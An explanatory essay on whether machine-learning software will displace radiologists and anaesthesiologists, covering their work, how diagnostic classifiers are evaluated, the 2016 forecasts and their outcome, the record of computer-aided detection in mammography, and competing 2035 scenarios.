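# Will AI replace radiologists and anaesthesiologists, and which of their tasks can safely be automated?

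## What radiologists and anaesthesiologists do, and how a classifier is scored

Radiologists use images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, CT and MRI scans, to find and treat disease. Anaesthesiologists (called anaesthetists in Britain) make patients unconscious or numb for surgery, keep their hearts and lungs working during it, and bring them round afterwards. The two specialties have little in common at the bedside, but both use data that a computer can take in directly, with radiology relying on pictures stored as numbers and anaesthesiology on a stream of signals from monitors. In 2016 the physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel predicted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from examples, would displace much of the work of radiologists and replace aspects of anaesthesiology within "years, not decades". Judging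 that forecast requires some knowledge of how these doctors spend their day and what it means to call software accurate.

### A radiologist's day

Before a scan, the radiologist reads the request from a family doctor or surgeon alongside the patient's history. The radiologist then chooses the machine, the part of the body to scan, the slice thickness, the radiation dose, and whether to inject contrast, a dye that makes blood vessels and many tumours stand out. Radiologists call this protocolling. A wrong choice can spoil the examination, however well someone reads the images afterwards. For example, the American College of Radiology's *Protocol Design and Optimization* describes the error of giving contrast to a patient with suspected kidney stones. Stones and contrast both look white on a CT scan, so the dye can hide the stones.

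The radiologist then reads the images, which can run to hundreds of slices for one CT scan, and compares them with earlier ones, because a lung nodule that has not changed in three years is less worrying than a new one. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests that the written report answer the referring doctor's question, mention anything that limits the examination, and end with an impression. The impression gives a specific diagnosis where possible, a list of candidates where not, and any further tests worth doing. If the scan shows a collapsed lung or a badly misplaced tube, the radiologist rings the ward as well as writing the report.

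Much of the rest is advice and hands-on work. Radiologists present cases at the meetings where surgeons and cancer doctors agree on treatment, supervise the technologists who run the scanners, and teach. They also run patient clinics and take biopsies, as the Royal College of Radiologists explains in *What does a clinical radiologist do?* Interventional radiologists treat patients through pinhole incisions, guided by live images.

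It is hard to pin down how much of their day radiologists spend reading scans. Observers who followed radiologists at three hospitals around Vancouver in 2012 found that they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images, 12.7% preparing and monitoring scans, and 10.9% on image-guided procedures, according to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz (2025) averaged the Vancouver data with a study of one trainee in brain imaging and got a much higher figure of 66.7%, which counts performing and interpreting scans together. Protocolling took another 5.5%, and talking to technologists, nurses, other doctors and patients took about 11%.

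In Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa uses the lower figure to argue that reading is a minority of the job. A commenter objected that the Vancouver total includes meals and personal time, as well as teaching and procedures that many radiologists do not do. The objection is fair, and the true share is probably above half for a radiologist who mainly reads scans. The share also varies with seniority. In the MRI unit of a German university hospital, Streit, Uhlig and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Workplace Analysis of Staff Requirement*, attributed 53% of the trainees' workload to reading and 34% to other duties. For the senior doctors, the figures were 40% and 47%. Case conferences, including preparation and follow-up, took the unit's trainees a combined total of just over three hours a day.

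### An anaesthesiologist's day

In the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *What do anaesthetists do?*, a trainee describes a typical day, arriving at the hospital at about 7.45 am and seeing the day's patients before they go into theatre. The anaesthetist finds out about any heart or lung disease, current medicines, allergies and earlier anaesthetics, then uses this information to make a plan and agree it with the patient. For a complicated operation on someone with serious heart or lung disease, planning may begin weeks or months ahead.

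NYSORA's *scope of anesthesia practice*, from a training organisation for the specialty, compares the anaesthetic to a flight. Take-off is induction, when drugs make the patient unconscious. Breathing usually weakens or stops within a minute or so, and the anaesthetist has to take over the airway, often by passing a tube into the windpipe. Failure to do this can cause brain damage in minutes. The cruise is maintenance, when the anaesthetist keeps the patient deeply enough asleep, sometimes for hours, and adjusts drugs, fluids and the ventilator as the surgeon operates. Landing is emergence, when the anaesthetist reverses the drugs and checks that the patient can breathe alone. Pain relief and recovery come after that.

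Most anaesthetics are uneventful, and much of an anaesthetist's value lies in handling emergencies such as sudden bleeding, a severe allergic reaction or an airway that will not open. Anaesthetists also work outside the operating theatre. Prospects' *Anaesthetist*, a British careers guide, lists intensive care, labour wards, pain clinics and emergency departments.

In the United States one anaesthesiologist often directs several anaesthetics at once, each in the hands of a nurse anaesthetist or an anaesthesiologist assistant. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, sets conditions for paying the doctor for this, which FindLaw's *Conditions for payment* reproduces. These require the doctor to examine the patient beforehand, prescribe the plan, take part in person in the most demanding stages, including induction and emergence, ensure that qualified people do the rest, check on the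 anaesthetic frequently, stay physically present and available for emergencies, and provide the care needed afterwards. The limit is four patients at a time. Above that, Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a company that administers Medicare claims, describes a separate, looser category called "medical supervision". American practice therefore already separates the long maintenance phase from the more dangerous induction and emergence, and leaves much of maintenance to someone other than the doctor, so maintenance is the obvious place to start automating.

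### Tasks and jobs

Economists who study automation break work into tasks, and Langlotz borrows their definition of a task as a unit of work activity that produces output. Calling a mammogram (a breast X-ray) normal is a task, and so is keeping a patient at a set depth of anaesthesia. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do, together with responsibility for the whole set.

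Software can take over a whole task without eliminating the job. It can also reduce the need for specialists just by making their tasks quicker. Displacement means that software does work specialists were paid to do, so the same output needs fewer specialist hours. Augmentation means that software increases what specialists can do while they keep the work. If a program cut reading time by a quarter, it would free about 17% of a radiologist's hours on Langlotz's estimate of the reading share, or about 9% on the Vancouver figure. These percentages don't measure the effect on employment, because the hospital may fill the freed hours with more scans.

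### From labelled scans to a decision

Most of the radiology software in dispute consists of classifiers, which take an input such as a scan and return a category or a score, for example the likelihood of cancer. Mousa writes in Works in Progress that most of these models detect one finding in one type of image, so a program that finds lung nodules on chest CT will not detect a broken rib in the same picture.

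Developers build a classifier from scans that already have labels, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". A label may come from a biopsy or from the agreement of two or three experts. "No cancer" is harder to confirm, because doctors don't normally biopsy women who seem healthy. Developers therefore label a mammogram "no cancer" if the woman isn't diagnosed with cancer within a set period afterwards. They also tend to discard dark, blurred or ambiguous images, so the remaining scans are clearer than those hospitals usually see.

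They then divide the scans into three sets, with no patient in more than one. The first set is for training. The program, usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, starts by giving each scan a more or less random score. A formula measures how far each score is from the label, and the training procedure changes each of these numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through the scans, the program learns to give cancers different scores from healthy breasts, without anyone writing a rule about what a tumour looks like. The developers use the second set, for validation, to compare versions and to stop training before the program starts memorising individual scans. They keep the third set back for the final test.

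The classifier outputs a score, and a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of cancer. Somebody has to choose an operating point, the threshold score above which the software flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, for example, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) used past mammograms with known outcomes to set the threshold so that the software would have found as many cancers as the radiologists had. That threshold fits the women and the machines that supplied those mammograms. If the clinic's patients or equipment differ, which engineers call distribution shift, the same threshold can detect a different share of cancers or raise a different number of false alarms.

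A hospital can also set two thresholds and use the software for triage, sorting cases by risk so that some get more, less or earlier human attention.

### Counting the right and wrong answers

Two measures describe the test itself. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. If 10,000 women come for breast screening and 60 of them have cancer, software with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5% finds 48 of the cancers and misses 12. It also wrongly flags 1.5% of the 9,940 women without cancer, or about 149.

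| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 149 | 197 |
| Cleared | 12 | 9,791 | 9,803 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

A flagged woman's chance of having cancer is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. Here it is 48 out of 197, or about 24%. About three in four flags are false alarms, even though the software correctly clears about 98.5% of healthy women, because healthy women outnumber women with cancer by more than 160 to one. Overall accuracy is even less useful, since the software classifies 98.4% of the women correctly and a program that cleared everyone would score 99.4%.

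Positive predictive value therefore depends on how common the disease is, while sensitivity and specificity in principle do not. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists, note that studies for regulatory approval commonly use samples in which about half the patients have the disease, to keep the numbers manageable. In such a sample the same software would have a positive predictive value of 98%, much higher than a buyer would see in a screening clinic, where the disease is rarer.

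The recall rate is the share of screened people whom the programme calls back for further tests. In machine-learning papers, "recall" instead means sensitivity. Here the recall rate would be about 2% if every flag led to a recall, but in practice that may not happen. Much of Europe uses double reading, in which two readers judge each mammogram and disagreements go to arbitration, while the United States mostly uses one reader.

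Moving the operating point changes all of these figures. Suppose a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 90% and cut specificity to 95%. The software would find 54 cancers instead of 48, but it would raise 497 false alarms instead of 149. That is 58 more healthy women flagged for each extra cancer found. Accuracy measures alone can't determine whether this trade is worth making, because that depends on the harm of a missed cancer, the harm of a needless biopsy and the number of people available to do the follow-up.

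Developers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from its highest setting to its lowest. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.95, about 497 of 9,940 healthy women would, on average, score higher than a given woman with cancer. The AUC is useful for comparing two programs on the same scans, but Klontzas and colleagues warn that a change in it has little direct clinical meaning.

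In a real clinic, nobody would know at the time about the 12 missed cancers in the example. Some would grow, cause a lump and be diagnosed before the next screening round. Cancers diagnosed between two rounds, after the earlier screen did not detect them, are called interval cancers. They are the nearest thing a screening programme has to a count of its failures, though a rough one, since some fast-growing tumours were not yet visible on the mammogram. Other missed cancers are found only at the next round, so measured sensitivity depends on how long researchers follow the women. Schurz and colleagues found that a short follow-up favours radiologists in comparisons with software, and they recommend at least three years. The likely reason for the effect is that most cancers diagnosed soon after a mammogram are the ones the radiologists themselves picked out.

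Trials of software often aim to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose the margin is five percentage points of sensitivity and the software scores one point below the radiologists, with a range of statistical uncertainty from 3.5 points below to 1.5 above. Even the low end of that range is within the margin, so the software is non-inferior. With a two-point margin, the same data would not show non-inferiority. The margin is a judgement about how much loss is tolerable, so it is the first thing to check when reading the results. In a trial with only 60 cancers, detecting or missing one changes sensitivity by 1.7 points, which is why screening trials enrol tens of thousands of women.

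### Why anaesthesia is a different problem

A mammogram stays the same while software scores it, and there is a right answer even if nobody knows it yet, whereas a patient on the operating table changes from minute to minute, partly because of what the anaesthetist has just done.

One job for software here is prediction, such as warning that blood pressure is about to fall. Sensitivity and specificity still apply, but they are harder to interpret, because if the doctor acts on a correct warning and the pressure holds, the warning counts as a false alarm.

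The other job is control. In *The Future of Anesthesia*, Cole, Cannesson and Warner (2025) describe a computer algorithm that receives a signal such as the patient's brain waves and adjusts the dose of a drug such as propofol, a common intravenous anaesthetic, to keep the patient within a chosen range. Engineers call this closed-loop control. Each dose affects later measurements, but only after a delay, because the drug needs time to reach the brain, so a controller that reacts only to the latest reading tends to give too much and then too little. Patients also differ in how strongly they respond, and the same patient needs more drug when the surgeon makes the incision than when there is little surgical stimulation.

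Researchers can test a new mammogram classifier on a hundred thousand stored images overnight, since its scores do not affect the images. This does not work for software that chooses anaesthetic doses, because stored records from operating theatres contain only what happened under the doses the anaesthetist chose, not what would have happened under others. Developers have to test this software on simulated patients and then on real ones, with a doctor standing by.

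No instrument measures unconsciousness directly, so there is no equivalent of a biopsy to settle whether a patient is unconscious. Monitors estimate it, commonly with the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 computed from brain waves. The usual target is about 40 to 60, and researchers can report how much of the operation a controller kept the patient in that range. A controller that acts only on BIS can hold it steady while blood pressure drifts. Cole and colleagues would ideally have a single master controller manage unconsciousness, fluids and circulation.

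## The case that software will displace these specialists

### The forecasts of 2016

*Predicting the Future* (Obermeyer and Emanuel, 2016), the best-known statement of the case, begins with the difference between two kinds of medical software. Older programs apply rules that experts wrote down, such as a list of drugs that interact badly. Machine learning works out its own rules from examples, much as a doctor does during hospital training. In the essay's example, a conventional statistical model that predicts a patient's risk of death might use a radiologist's reading of a chest X-ray, such as "normal" or "effusion" (fluid around the lung), as one of its inputs. A learning algorithm can look for useful patterns in the X-ray's millions of pixels itself, so it can skip the radiologist's reading.

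The argument is that radiologists, and the pathologists who examine tissue samples, mostly interpret digital images, which a hospital can send to an algorithm instead. Their judgements are often binary, such as malignant or benign, which gives developers clear labels, and there are huge collections of images to train on. Algorithms also need no sleep, so they perform as well at 2 a.m. as at 9 a.m. Obermeyer and Emanuel expected machines to become more accurate than doctors soon, after which patient-safety campaigners would increasingly press for algorithms over humans. Citing a 2008 trial, they wrote that software could already replace the second radiologist in the double reading of mammograms.

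They made a weaker claim about anaesthesia and critical care, predicting that machine learning would replace only "aspects" of them. They gave the anaesthesia forecast one sentence, and their only reason was that algorithms will monitor and interpret streaming data from the patient's body. They did not mention giving drugs or managing an airway. The arguments from stored images and clear labels don't apply to anaesthesia either, because no test establishes whether a patient was unconscious. "Aspects" was a sensible limit, since watching monitors is a real part of the job and the part that the argument fits best.

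The essay also lists obstacles. An algorithm may learn accidental patterns in its training data and look more accurate than it is, so developers have to test it on patients from other places or periods. It often needs millions of examples, and developers have to build and validate a separate model for each diagnosis. Obermeyer and Emanuel gave this last requirement as a reason diagnostic software in general would arrive more slowly, but it applies equally to radiology programs that each detect a single finding.

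Emanuel went further in a second article that year, *The End of Radiology?* (Chockley and Emanuel, 2016), which called machine learning the ultimate threat to radiology. That claim is about whether the job survives, whereas radiology could lose much of its work and continue as a smaller or different specialty.

The most quoted forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks and later won a Nobel Prize. According to Data Skeptic, a podcast on machine learning, he said at a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence that people should stop training radiologists now. In The New Republic's version, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He added that there were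 already plenty of radiologists. According to one forum user's paraphrase in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, his reason was that software can get far more experience. A network can train on more scans than a radiologist could see in a lifetime.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected, including the AI researchers Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio. The argument seemed compelling at the time because deep learning made predictions and had just had striking success with images. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which needs more support. Even if software reads scans better than doctors, it makes sense to stop training radiologists only if hospitals will need fewer of them by the time today's trainees qualify. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knew at least a few people who chose other careers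 because of such predictions.

### What became of the forecasts

Both 2016 forecasts have reached their deadlines. Hinton's five years ended in 2021 and his ten in 2026. The forum user took him to mean that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, setting aside any legal requirement for a doctor. Obermeyer and Emanuel gave only a vague timescale for displacement, "years, not decades", but they wrote that better diagnosis across medicine would come more slowly, over the next decade. This implies that radiologists should have been displaced before the autumn of 2026.

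Hinton's forecast was wrong about the job. In a tenth-anniversary commentary, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) reports that radiologists are still in demand and that health systems struggle to staff the imaging teams around them. The forecast has a better record on accuracy for particular scans, and the main evidence for this is the screening trials. The anaesthesia forecast has the same deadline, but "aspects" is so loose that almost any useful monitoring software would satisfy it.

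Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images, and radiologists to become much more efficient and more accurate.

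In another interview he admitted two more mistakes. He had assumed that more efficient radiologists would mean fewer radiologists, but in practice hospitals do more scans. He had also based his picture of the profession on one former student, who did not much like people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. These admissions matter more than the one about timing, because if radiologists who work faster are given more scans to read, the job losses he forecast may never happen.

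### The case in 2026

Some of the people making the case run hospitals that employ radiologists. Mitchell Katz is a doctor and the chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. At a forum in New York on 25 March 2026, he said that hospitals could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. He proposed that software read images first and radiologists look only at those it flags as abnormal. He expected major savings and wider access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital group with tight margins, agreed and called the idea a game-changer.

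In the earlier example of 10,000 mammograms, a radiologist under Katz's plan would look at only the 197 that the software flagged. No doctor would see the rest, including the 12 cancers that the software missed. A radiologist reading every mammogram would miss some cancers too, so the merit of the plan depends on whether the software or the radiologist misses more, and on how many false alarms each raises.

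Another panellist, David Lubarsky, who heads the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that his system's software was better than human readers and that, for women not at high risk, a negative result was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. How good that is depends on how many of these women have cancer. The figure would imply a sensitivity of about 95% if 60 in 10,000 did, as in the example, but about 85% if only 20 did. Radiology Business gives no cancer rate, follow-up period or false-alarm count alongside the remark, and without them nobody can tell whether the software beats a radiologist.

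Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that reading by AI alone would immediately cause patient harm and death. Katz treats accuracy and safety as settled and the law as the obstacle, while Suhail disputes that AI is accurate and safe enough. Shortly before, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had gone further than Katz, saying in a podcast interview that AI had already taken over radiologists' core function and freed them for the human side of the job. Radiology Business called that claim false.

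In "The augmentation myth", a 2026 paper in *European Radiology*, Cuocolo and Huisman dispute the common reassurance that AI will augment doctors and not replace them. They argue that AI pays for itself only by saving labour. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Augmented AI and AMA Thinking* (2026), a blog post on the paper, points out that the American Medical Association gives the same reassurance. The association prefers "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the largest section of its position paper on AI covers "augmentative" software, which by definition does not replace a doctor's work.

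A hospital's budget shows why the economic claim is plausible:

1. Software costs money to buy, install and maintain, so it has to raise income or cut some other cost.
2. If insurers pay the same for a scan however the hospital reads it, greater accuracy brings in no extra money, though patients benefit.
3. The large cost left to cut is specialists' time.
4. A radiologist who reads every scan in full and then looks at the software's output as well spends more time, not less.
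5. The software therefore pays for itself only if the radiologist spends less time on each scan, or none.

The conclusion is displacement, even if the hospital calls it augmentation.

The word "only" is too strong, and step 2 is the weak point. A national health service that pays for cancer treatment as well as for scans may gain from finding tumours earlier. A hospital paid per scan can use the time saved to do more scans, in which case the software pays for itself and nobody loses a job. The software may also not pay for itself at all. Isabel Molwitz, a radiologist who led a systematic review, found the evidence on cost-effectiveness sparse and incomplete, according to *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*, from the Radiological Society of North America. She sees "no universal AI dividend", since the value depends on where and how a hospital uses the software. If Cuocolo and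 Huisman are right about labour, hospitals that can't cut specialist time have little financial reason to buy it.

Displacement could also lower pay instead of cutting jobs. In 2025, Heathcote Ruthven, a sales strategist at a radiology company, and the radiologist Christoph Agten predicted that most of the gains from AI would go to employers, vendors and private-equity firms, Ward reported in *Who will get rich out of radiology AI?*. Their reasoning, given in an extract on Tom Wade's medical blog, relies on the economist James Bessen's work showing that automation tends to shift value from labour to capital. They advise radiologists to acquire a share in their practice, move into areas that are hard to automate, or consider another career.

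### The premises

The arguments from 2016 and 2026 overlap, and together they need five premises:

1. Accuracy: software judges the images at least as well as a specialist.
2. Transfer: it stays that accurate in ordinary hospitals, with patients and scanners its developers never saw.
3. Independence: its result can stand without a doctor checking each case.
4. Permission: regulators, insurers and courts let hospitals rely on it.
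5. Fixed demand: the number of scans does not grow enough to use up the hours saved.

If all five hold, hospitals need fewer specialist hours. The 2016 argument was mostly about accuracy. Obermeyer and Emanuel saw the problem of transfer and proposed a test for it, but did not discuss how demand might respond. Katz assumed accuracy, transfer and independence, and presented permission as the thing to change. Hinton's revised forecast drops independence for now, since a radiologist remains involved in most interpretations.

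The time software saves depends largely on whether a doctor must still read each scan. If so, the software can only make reading faster; otherwise, it saves the whole reading time but removes the chance for a human to catch its errors. A hospital may be able to let software work alone on one narrow task, such as clearing normal mammograms, but not on a CT scan of the whole abdomen, so each task needs its own evidence.

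Software that took over all image reading would change radiology enormously but would not end the specialty, because reading is only part of the job. *Reconfiguring work*, a 2026 paper on the future of the profession, criticises the inference that a profession is at risk if AI can replicate one of its core tasks. The size of the risk depends on how much of the day that task fills, and estimates of the share radiologists spend reading range from 36.4% to 66.7%.

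Growing demand for scans can cancel out a smaller saving in radiologists' time. *Jevons Paradox* (Fiehler, 2026) contrasts the 2016 forecast with William Stanley Jevons's 1865 argument that using fuel more economically increases its consumption. Suppose software took over 30% of reading outright. On the higher estimate of how much of their time radiologists spend reading, that would free 20% of their hours, and a hospital would need its original number of radiologists again once it did 25% more scans. On the lower estimate, it would need them again after only about 12% more. Both scan figures assume that the rest of the job grows in step with the scans. The case for displacement therefore depends on software taking over a large share of reading or on imaging growing slowly.

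For anaesthesia, accuracy means keeping a patient's changing condition within safe limits, and independence means that fewer qualified people need to stay in the room, or that one doctor can safely oversee more rooms. Demand is also less elastic in one respect, because a cheaper anaesthetic is rarely a reason to have an operation. Permission is a tighter constraint. As long as Medicare makes payment depend on the directing doctor taking part in induction and emergence, software that manages the maintenance phase would probably save the time of the nurse anaesthetist or assistant beside the patient before it saved the anaesthesiologist's.

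## The case that specialists will stay, and what the two sides dispute

### Radiologists as information specialists

Many people who expect radiologists to stay accept that software will read scans well. Two months after Obermeyer and Emanuel's essay, the radiologist Saurabh Jha and the cardiologist Eric Topol made this argument in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Jha explained why in Diagnostic Imaging's *Q&A* (2016). Reading a chest X-ray used to take subjective judgement. CT shows disease more clearly but can produce 4,000 images, and Jha believed that working through them took little thought and that a machine could do it.

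Jha and Topol therefore proposed merging radiology with pathology and calling the new doctors "information specialists", according to AuntMinnie's *Should radiologists and pathologists unite to master AI?* Software would extract the findings from images and tissue. The specialist would decide which findings matter, advise on whether another test is worth doing, and put the results together for the doctor treating the patient. If a young athlete fainted and a heart tracing showed a pattern that can indicate heart muscle disease, the specialist would compare it with genetic results or data from a wearable device and judge whether it was a false alarm. Training would take no longer than now, with less practice in recognising patterns and more data science and genomics.

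This proposal does more to protect the role than the number of jobs. Jha and Topol suggested that one information specialist could handle screening for an entire African town. That would greatly help a town with no radiologist, but a city that already employs twenty might need fewer. Jha also asked whether machines and bedside doctors could manage without doctors who rarely see patients, and answered that there is too much information for any one clinician to master. Topol warned that medicine was in effect heading towards replacing radiologists unless someone worked out how to combine them with the machines.

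### Narrow tools and growing demand

Deena Mousa's 2025 essay in Works in Progress makes a fuller case and disputes more of the premises. Mousa argues first that the tools cover too little. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models, but about 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American scans. Each model usually looks for a single finding, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover a modest part of a day's work, and would get separate answers rather than an overall description of the scan.

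Rare diseases are a particular problem because developers have few examples to train on. In the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?*, Langlotz said in 2019 that AI was impressive at identifying "horses" (common diagnoses) but a long way from recognising "zebras" (rare ones). Of Mousa's points, narrow coverage is the one that better software would most directly remove, and she accepts that models trained on many tasks may widen that coverage.

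She also argues that even an accurate tool may have to remain an assistant, because regulators demand much more of software that works without a doctor and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover it. She adds that reading scans is less than half of the job, though that claim depends on the disputed Vancouver figure of 36%.

Her last argument is that doctors order more scans when radiologists read them faster. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year of the change at Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity had risen by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT, and the hospital laid none of them off. American hospitals that went digital cut the typical wait for a report on an emergency department X-ray from 76 hours to 38. Doctors ordered more scans as the wait shortened, and imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and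 2008.

But demand does not always grow enough to save the jobs. With 60% more scans, hospitals would need about 26% more radiologist hours if productivity rose 27%, but about 19% fewer if it rose 98%. Scanners also became faster in those years, so quicker reading was only one cause of the growth in scans.

Digital images made each reading quicker, but every extra scan still needed a radiologist. If software reports normal chest X-rays with no doctor looking, a hospital can double the number of them without adding reading time. Growing demand therefore protects radiologists only if each new scan takes up some of their time, so this part of Mousa's case depends on her claims about law and coverage.

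### Computer-aided detection

Mousa's strongest evidence that good test results can mislead comes from mammography. In the 1990s companies developed computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. Early laboratory studies were encouraging, and the FDA approved it in 1998. Three years later American radiologists still used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

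Joshua Fenton and colleagues carried out the first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary clinics, examining 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres in three US states. Seven of the centres adopted CAD during the study. *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (US National Institutes of Health, 2007) reports that with CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women and 20% more women had a biopsy, but there was no clear gain in early detection. Fenton's team estimated that for each additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, 156 women had a needless recall and 14 had a needless biopsy.

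AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* lists reasonable objections from supporters of CAD. Radiologists had used CAD for only 7% of the mammograms, and those who worked with it were different from those who worked without it. A year later Matthew Gromet, who led breast imaging at a large practice in Charlotte, published a study in which CAD improved sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls.

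Lehman and colleagues largely answered the objections. They analysed 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four-fifths of them read with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. These differences could be due to chance. Among the 107 radiologists who used CAD only some of the time, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this comparison, and radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult cases. The study is good evidence that CAD did not help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

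False marks partly explain the failure. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist has to dismiss nearly all of them and still notice the one that matters. A missing mark can also mislead the radiologist. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, 20 breast screening specialists using the software identified barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while another group reading the same films without it identified 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had not marked.

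Clinics kept using CAD long after these results. Radiology Business reported that 91.4% of American digital mammography centres had it in 2008 and 92.3% had it in 2016. By the time Medicare stopped paying extra for it in 2018, CAD was costing American healthcare more than $400 million a year. According to UCLA Health, Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, who drew lessons from CAD for today's AI, want Medicare to tie payment to better patient outcomes and not just to technical performance.

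### The British trial

Obermeyer and Emanuel based their claim that algorithms can replace the second reader of a mammogram on a CAD trial that had much better results. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Gilbert, Astley and colleagues randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English screening centres to double reading, to one reader with CAD, or to both. They assigned 28 of every 30 women to both, so they could compare the two methods on about 29,000 mammograms. In this group, double reading detected 199 of 227 cancers and one reader with CAD detected 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with one reader and CAD.

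The English and American results conflict partly because Gilbert and colleagues compared CAD with a second human reader, whereas Fenton and Lehman compared reading with CAD to reading without it. But some conflict remains. Mousa cites pooled studies in which a second human reader increased the number of cancers detected by a single reader and CAD did not. If that were true everywhere, one reader with CAD should have done worse than two readers in England, which did not happen. Reading the same women's mammograms both ways is a stronger design than comparing different clinics, so the English result is probably right for those three centres. The American studies are the better guide to what happens when hundreds of radiologists adopt a tool because an insurer pays for it.

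Even if the trial's results are correct, they are not enough to support Obermeyer and Emanuel's forecast, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram and judged every mark CAD made. Replacing one reader with CAD would save a lot of labour where double reading is standard, but most American clinics had no second reader to replace.

The two sides dispute how far this history applies to newer software. Elmore, who helps lead a trial called PRISM, warned in a comment on a newsletter by Topol against repeating the mistakes of the CAD era. Lehman told RSNA that results from studies in which radiologists read selected mammograms with AI are unlikely to translate directly to community clinics, because the selected mammograms include far more cancers than a clinic sees. Both warnings concern weak evidence, and good trials in real screening programmes would answer them. CAD also assisted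 doctors, so its failure is weak evidence about software working alone. Mousa herself notes that software working alone might perform closer to its test results, because there would be no doctor whose behaviour might change. Someone who wants software to clear normal mammograms unaided could cite CAD in support.

### Three radiologists of 2035

*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) compares three job descriptions for a radiologist in 2035. Amine Korchi and Christoph Agten are radiologists, and Jan Beger has worked in medical imaging IT for more than 20 years. Each wrote one description independently, using the same template. Their positions fall between wholesale replacement and business as usual. All three expect software to handle most routine scans while radiologists remain accountable for the results, but they disagree about how many radiologists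 there will be and how good the jobs will be.

| | Korchi | Beger | Agten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scans | Software assists | Software drafts, radiologist validates | Software reports, people audit |
| Number of radiologists | Grows | Falls | Falls, and splits into tiers |
| Job security | Strong for all | Strong for those who keep a job | High at the top, low for auditors |

Korchi expects AI to create new reasons to scan, such as measurements that predict how a disease will develop, and expects demand to grow faster than each radiologist's output. Beger expects demand to grow more slowly than output, arguing that automation has reduced the number of workers per unit of output in other industries and that radiology is not obviously exempt. Beger also expects the remaining work to be harder, because radiologists will no longer see the easy scans and will be responsible for reports that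 software wrote.

Agten predicts that radiology will split into three jobs. A small, highly paid elite will handle the most complex cases and oversee the software. A second group will do hands-on work that software cannot do, such as ultrasound and guiding needles. The third and largest group will work remotely, checking the software's reports at high volume for little more than a trainee's pay. The reasoning is that many radiologists can do routine reading, so their pay falls when demand for it falls, but someone still has to sign the reports. Beger and colleagues concede that this scenario has the least direct evidence, since no health system yet uses software on that scale without a radiologist. They are also inconsistent about the number of radiologists, which falls in their table but may not shrink dramatically according to their text.

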